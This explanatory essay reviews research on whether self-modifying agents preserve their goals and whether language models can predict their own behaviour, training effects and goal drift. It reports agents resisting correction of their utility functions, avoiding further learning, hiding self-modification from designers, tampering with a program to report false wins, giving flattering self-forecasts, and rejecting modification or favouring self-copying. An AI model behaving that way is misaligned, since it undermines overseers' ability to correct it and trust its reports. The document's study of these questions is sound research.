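Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goals alone, because, like a sophisticated planner, it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function. The proof covers only situations the agent actually reaches. It also allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the program to run faster.

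Whether an agent preserves its goals depends on whether it foresees how changing itself would affect its later actions and whether it evaluates those effects by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues call agents that do both "realistic", and say it is "nearly tautological" that they perform well as measured by their original goals. Their theorem is more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction about AI systems, since it doesn't show that anyone will build realistic agents. They warn that agents built to maximise their reward at every time step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to change their goals.

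The first condition is also hard to meet. The agent in the model knows exactly what each change would do, but a real agent would have to work this out from its code, and the Löbian obstacle limits what it could prove about a rewritten version of itself.

Keeping the same utility function doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The realistic agent won't use the bug, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

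Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. He showed that an agent that can replace its own policy will always keep the one it has, under three assumptions:

- The agent discounts the future at a constant rate.
- Its environment can neither read nor alter its program.
- It changes itself only for a strict improvement.

Hibbard defended the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing itself for no gain. But the assumption can hide a problem. The ignorant agent in the table values both options at 5, so it would keep its utility function only because Hibbard's rule breaks the tie that way. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard showed an optimal agent *can* leave itself alone, which is true even of ignorant agents. They showed that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

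Neither proof covers Omohundro's example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge. That agent benefits because its enemies can see the change, but Everitt and colleagues assume that changes to the agent don't affect what it later observes.

### An unaltered program whose preferences change

Hibbard's assumption about discounting matters because an agent can come to disagree with its earlier self without any change to its program. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until it arrives. On Tuesday, the agent must choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

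The agent has to change its program to keep its Monday preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could divide by 1 + t + m instead, where m is the number of days since it made the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1 and the rewards are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, as they were the day before, so it waits for the 30. A person with the same problem usually has to rely on a precommitment, but this agent can stop its later self from wanting to take the 16.

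Omohundro's reasoning still applies, since the agent judges the future by its present preferences, but his conclusion is no longer enough to predict what the agent will want. An observer also has to know whether and when the agent will change its discounting. For example, if it waits from Monday until Thursday to make the change, it will from then on weigh dates as it did on Thursday, not as it did on Monday.

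Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not make the change. Its designers may have locked its utility function, or it may want to hide from them that it can alter itself. It might also control its later self in other ways, such as by making that self less intelligent or less well informed, so that it would follow the old plan rather than risk a bad decision of its own. That would be dangerous in a situation the earlier self hadn't foreseen.

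Some researchers think that an AI system whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are time-inconsistent. This doesn't follow, since some ways of discounting may be much more likely to emerge than others. But their argument does show that an agent can be rational in the economists' sense and still disagree with its later self.

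### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices can fall slightly short. They considered an agent whose first choice, including any change to itself, is worth at most ε less than the best one. By step t, the value it loses from then on, compared with what its original policy would have achieved, can on average be as large as

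min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the most any future can be worth is 10, and ε is 0.1.

| Steps since the start | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.36 |
| 44 | 10 |

Discounting explains why the loss grows. Losing everything from the 44th step onwards lowers the value measured at the start by 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. This is less than 0.1, so the agent could adopt a program that will ruin its future from that point and still count as nearly optimal. If an agent couldn't change itself and every choice it made was within 0.1 of the best, it could lose at most 0.1 at that step.

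If the designers care less about the distant future, they lose only 0.1 from the agent's mistake. But they may have added discounting just because planning far ahead takes too much computing power. In that case, they could lose almost everything they wanted from the system in the long run.

Errors in the agent's knowledge don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether or not it can change itself. It will protect its slightly wrong utility function just as a realistic agent protects the right one. Tětek and colleagues found the same for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, although the size of the loss differs.

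These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Their model limits the size of errors but doesn't include how likely each size is. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that no human corrects it. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own mistakes would be more reluctant to change itself.

*SUN* (2026), a paper on how learning agents explore, gives a narrower result. Its agent chooses its goal again at every step. If actions have predictable results and the agent values every goal correctly, it keeps the same goal until it gets there. This is because each step towards a goal divides that goal's value by the discount factor γ, and no rival's value can rise by a larger factor. With γ at 0.9, a goal worth 0.81 rises to 0.90 after one step, while a rival worth 0.80 can rise to no more than 0.89.

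But if the agent overrated a goal when choosing it, the goal may look worse as the agent approaches it, and the agent may switch to another. The optimizer's curse makes such overrating likely. The goals in *SUN* are only targets for exploration, so an agent could switch between them without changing its utility function.

### Changes from outside

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that an agent makes to itself. When developers train a system, they change it from outside, and its present goals need not affect the result. To predict its later goals, the system would then have to predict what its developers will do.

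If designers found that they had given a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent would resist correction, because the correction would make things worse as judged by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop learning.

Designers might avoid the second problem by making the learning part of a fixed utility function. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey (2011) in which an agent has a set of possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on what it observes. The agent can then treat new evidence as information about what it already wants to achieve. It is more like Effie, who expected to find out how worthwhile an army career was, than Aneri, whose values would change if she joined the police.

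An agent's goals may also depend on the environments it encounters after training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that learns from its environments how to balance completing a task against following rules of conduct. How long this learning lasts depends on how deep it went, what the agent remembers and which environments it encounters later. If the learning is cumulative, deeper training takes proportionally more exposure to reverse. Knowing such an agent's present goals therefore isn't enough to predict its later ones. Because learned conduct can be reversed, the paper raises the question of whether designers should build in some rules instead.

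### Systems with no utility function to protect

Goal preservation is hardest to apply to a system that has no explicit utility function. Omohundro accepted that designers might leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, but argued that a system able to predict its own later changes would want to make its goals explicit so that those changes would serve them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by contrast, limits its claims to future systems whose utility functions assign value to states of the world. It excludes the reinforcement learning agents of its time, which aimed only to maximise reward.

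Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that existing AI systems are algorithms and don't seek goals. But an algorithm can choose actions by comparing their predicted results, as a chess program does. Such an algorithm would have a reason to protect its goals only if it also compared the predicted results of changing itself.

Even a system that does this may have preferences that don't fit any utility function. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep traveling in circles, using up its resources for no gain. He expects a system that examines itself to remove such flaws. This agent would have to give up at least one of its three preferences, but they don't determine which one. Depending on what it gives up, it could end up preferring any of the cities,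 so even a complete list of its present preferences wouldn't be enough to predict where it will later want to live.

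## How well language models predict their own behaviour

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Its developers don't write a utility function into it, so they can't predict its behaviour by reading one, but they can ask it what it would do. If its answers were reliable, they could learn how it would act in situations too dangerous or expensive to stage. An agent built on the model could also use these predictions to plan, as Self-AIXI does.

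To test a model's self-predictions, researchers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. They then put the model in that situation in a separate conversation and compare its behaviour with its prediction.

### Asking, then checking

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to imagine continuing a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount" and to give the second character of the continuation. If the model continued the phrase with "Fuji" in a new conversation, the right answer was "u". Asking for a property of the output kept the model from just producing the output. The researchers also asked models whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be odd or even, and whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

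At first, language models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using 30,000 questions about its own behaviour with the correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model may improve in this way just by learning from the examples how it tends to behave, without any inside knowledge of itself. To test for such knowledge, Binder and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it apparently has information that isn't in the record, which researchers call privileged access.

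| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

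The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without giving it any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, by working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked to predict. That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response.

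The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Llama predicted whether it would give in to influences such as the question "Are you sure?" with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5 per cent. These 2024 results give some reason to trust a trained model's forecast of its next word, but the models failed to predict their extended behaviour, which a long-term plan requires.

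### Describing what training has taught

A model may still be able to describe its general tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that these models could describe what they did, with statements like "The code I write is insecure". Such a statement is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict which programs will be unsafe.

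Another experiment measured how precise such descriptions can be. Researchers fine-tuned models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for each attribute, as someone choosing a flat might care a lot about noise and little about rent. They then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, the reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and models without the fine-tuning gave reports unrelated to them.

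The review points out that the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then retrieved without observing how it decides. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know the current weights, but a stored fact could go out of date if later training changes them.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model's descriptions of its own behaviour stay accurate when that behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to predict whether its answer to an exam question would change if someone removed a hint. The training examples all described the model's behaviour before this training, but the training itself changed that behaviour slightly. When the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for judgements about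 people's conduct in personal stories, and 63 per cent for whether the model would refuse a request.

This worked only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that, its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new one. A user who doesn't know how developers trained a model therefore can't assume its description of itself is up to date.

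### Disagreement about inside knowledge

Later studies disagree about whether models have privileged access. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model trained to explain its own internal workings generally did so better than a different model trained to explain the first model's workings, even if the other model was much more capable.

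Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied explanations without any special training. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Another model then predicted the first model's judgement of a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The value of an explanation is

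(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The score is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent gives a score of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 per cent. The models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Substituting an explanation by a different model that had made the same judgement lowered the score by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models seem to have had some knowledge of themselves that other models lacked, but most of the benefit came from information another model could also have given.

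Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no privileged access in a similar task. The researchers collected odd behaviour from realistic conversations and edited the user's message to test what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

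Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The training helped considerably, but a model trained on another model's record predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did. They ran this comparison on only two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small.

Two other tests also found no advantage. In the first, models judged temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with inside knowledge should judge its own temperature better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The second test, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), compared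 models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

Even when a model predicts itself best, this may be because it resembles itself most. Some researchers argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others. He attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned, and says it doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

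The favourable results mostly concern single answers or explanations of a particular decision, and even on these the evidence is mixed. Someone who wants to know why a model made a judgement can reasonably treat its explanation as one piece of evidence, but should also change details of the case and see whether the judgement changes.

### Habits across many situations

Developers usually want to know how often a model will do something, and in which circumstances. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict this about themselves, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, misuse and lying under pressure. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user disagreed. They asked the model to predict the rate for each subject, then calculated the correlation between the predicted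 and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself and sees a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| It is asked about itself and sees a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| It is asked about itself and sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
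| It is asked about AI agents in general and sees the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models are asked about themselves and see the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Its answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants.

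Similarity between models can't fully explain why they predict themselves poorly. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model. The share was only about 4 per cent in a test of ability, since models find the same subjects hard, but about 97 per cent in tests of whether agents break their operators' policies. The models still predicted themselves poorly in the policy tests, but they saw only the opening of each task, so the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction may also have lowered their scores.

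Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The students who expected to meet a deadline much earlier than their classmates made a similar mistake. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence. Asking it what a typical AI agent would do gives a less biased forecast that is at least as accurate.

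Blandfort and Pawar found that self-reports from larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as inaccurate as those from smaller models, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations could change along with its behaviour, but they tested individual answers rather than rates. Blandfort and Pawar think this difference matters because a model computes a single answer in one go, so training may connect that computation to a report about it. A rate across hundreds of situations doesn't appear in any one computation, so the model can only memorise it.

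In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, three times on each of 86 everyday tasks. They recorded 23 habits, such as whether an agent asks questions before answering and whether it states its assumptions. When asked how they typically behave, the models correctly named their most common behaviour for about half of the habits.

Records of the models' past behaviour were more useful than asking the models. Profiles built from entirely different sets of tasks still distinguished the models, so an agent's habits on one set help predict its habits on another. A user who needs to know whether an AI travel agent will silently assume that she has a car would learn more from checking what it did in earlier tasks than from asking it.

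### Predicting success

An agent deciding whether to start a task has to predict whether it can finish. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer Claude models seemed less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend.

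These forecasts would help an agent choose the easier of two tasks, but not decide whether to attempt either. Suppose it gains one point for a success and loses one for a failure, so it should accept a task only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it estimates 90 per cent for one task and 70 per cent for another, when the true chances are 60 and 40 per cent, it will rank them correctly but wrongly accept the second.

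*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents that had seen a proposed solution gave less accurate probabilities of success than agents that hadn't started, and were worse at telling success from failure. Adversarial prompting, which directs the agent to look for faults in the solution, gave the most accurate probabilities. The result therefore still needs checking when an agent reports that it has probably succeeded.

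Agents can also revise their estimates during a task. Researchers often score such estimates by the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the event happens than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted simulated household tasks and estimated its chance of success at each step. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.78 across all steps of 64 tasks. But before its first step, it gave every task a probability of 0.50, so those initial estimates did not distinguish the tasks it would complete from the ones it would fail.

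The 0.78 may not reflect much self-knowledge either. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so an observer who knew only how many steps had passed could do as well by steadily lowering its estimate of success. This model is far weaker than current ones, which may revise their estimates better. But any agent's estimates need to be informative at the start, when there is still time to choose a different task.

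### Keeping to a goal

An agent that correctly predicts it can do a task may still pursue something else. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when other goals compete for its attention, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. For example, an agent told to maximise profit might normally put 90 per cent of its money into the most profitable shares. If it puts only 60 per cent there after many messages urging it to reduce emissions, it has drifted by 30 percentage points.

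All the agents Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift from their goal more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to abandon it. The researchers found evidence that this happened partly because the agents increasingly repeated patterns from earlier in the conversation. The theorems on goal preservation don't rule this out, because they apply only to agents that choose their actions by an explicit utility function.

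More recent agents resist such pressure better. In a simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares for a fictional hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. They mostly kept to the goal when someone pressed them to drop it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see what it had done, they often drifted the same way.

An agent might therefore truthfully report its goal at the start and still abandon it because of what it reads later. To judge a plan that runs for weeks, an overseer needs to know what will be in the agent's record by then, especially if several agents will share the work. Both studies measured whether agents drifted, but neither tested whether the agents could have predicted it.

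### Predicting the effects of further training

Training can change a model more deeply than a long conversation can. In some published cases, models appear to have acted on a prediction that training would change their values. These cases don't show that the predictions were accurate, and very few studies have tested that.

In the closest test, *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of examples and measured whether each model became more prone to any of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy. Training on a narrow flaw, such as sycophantic business advice, can make a model misbehave much more broadly, so the effect isn't always obvious from the examples.

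In one part of the study, each of five held-out models saw 100 of the training examples and predicted how the training would change it. These self-forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Outside models that were asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.653, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Chen and colleagues note that the five models were weaker than the outside forecasters, so they may have failed because they are poor forecasters in general rather than because they lack self-knowledge.

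A system that combined several kinds of evidence scored 0.801. A language model first reads the training examples and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the misbehaviour has followed training in other models and how often the model in question already shows it. This method resembles reference class forecasting, and it worked much better than asking the model about its future behaviour.

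The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how well anyone can predict changes in a model's behaviour in open conversation. It also didn't test whether a model can predict changes in its ordinary preferences, such as which tasks it would choose.

A model's stated attitude to being changed is also easy to alter. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned models on statements about what the models are. Some of the models then rejected modifications to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than before, even when the statements mentioned no goals or preferences. The researchers asked only about imagined scenarios and did not test whether the models would act on their answers. A model's objection to a change may therefore depend on how its developers happened to describe it.
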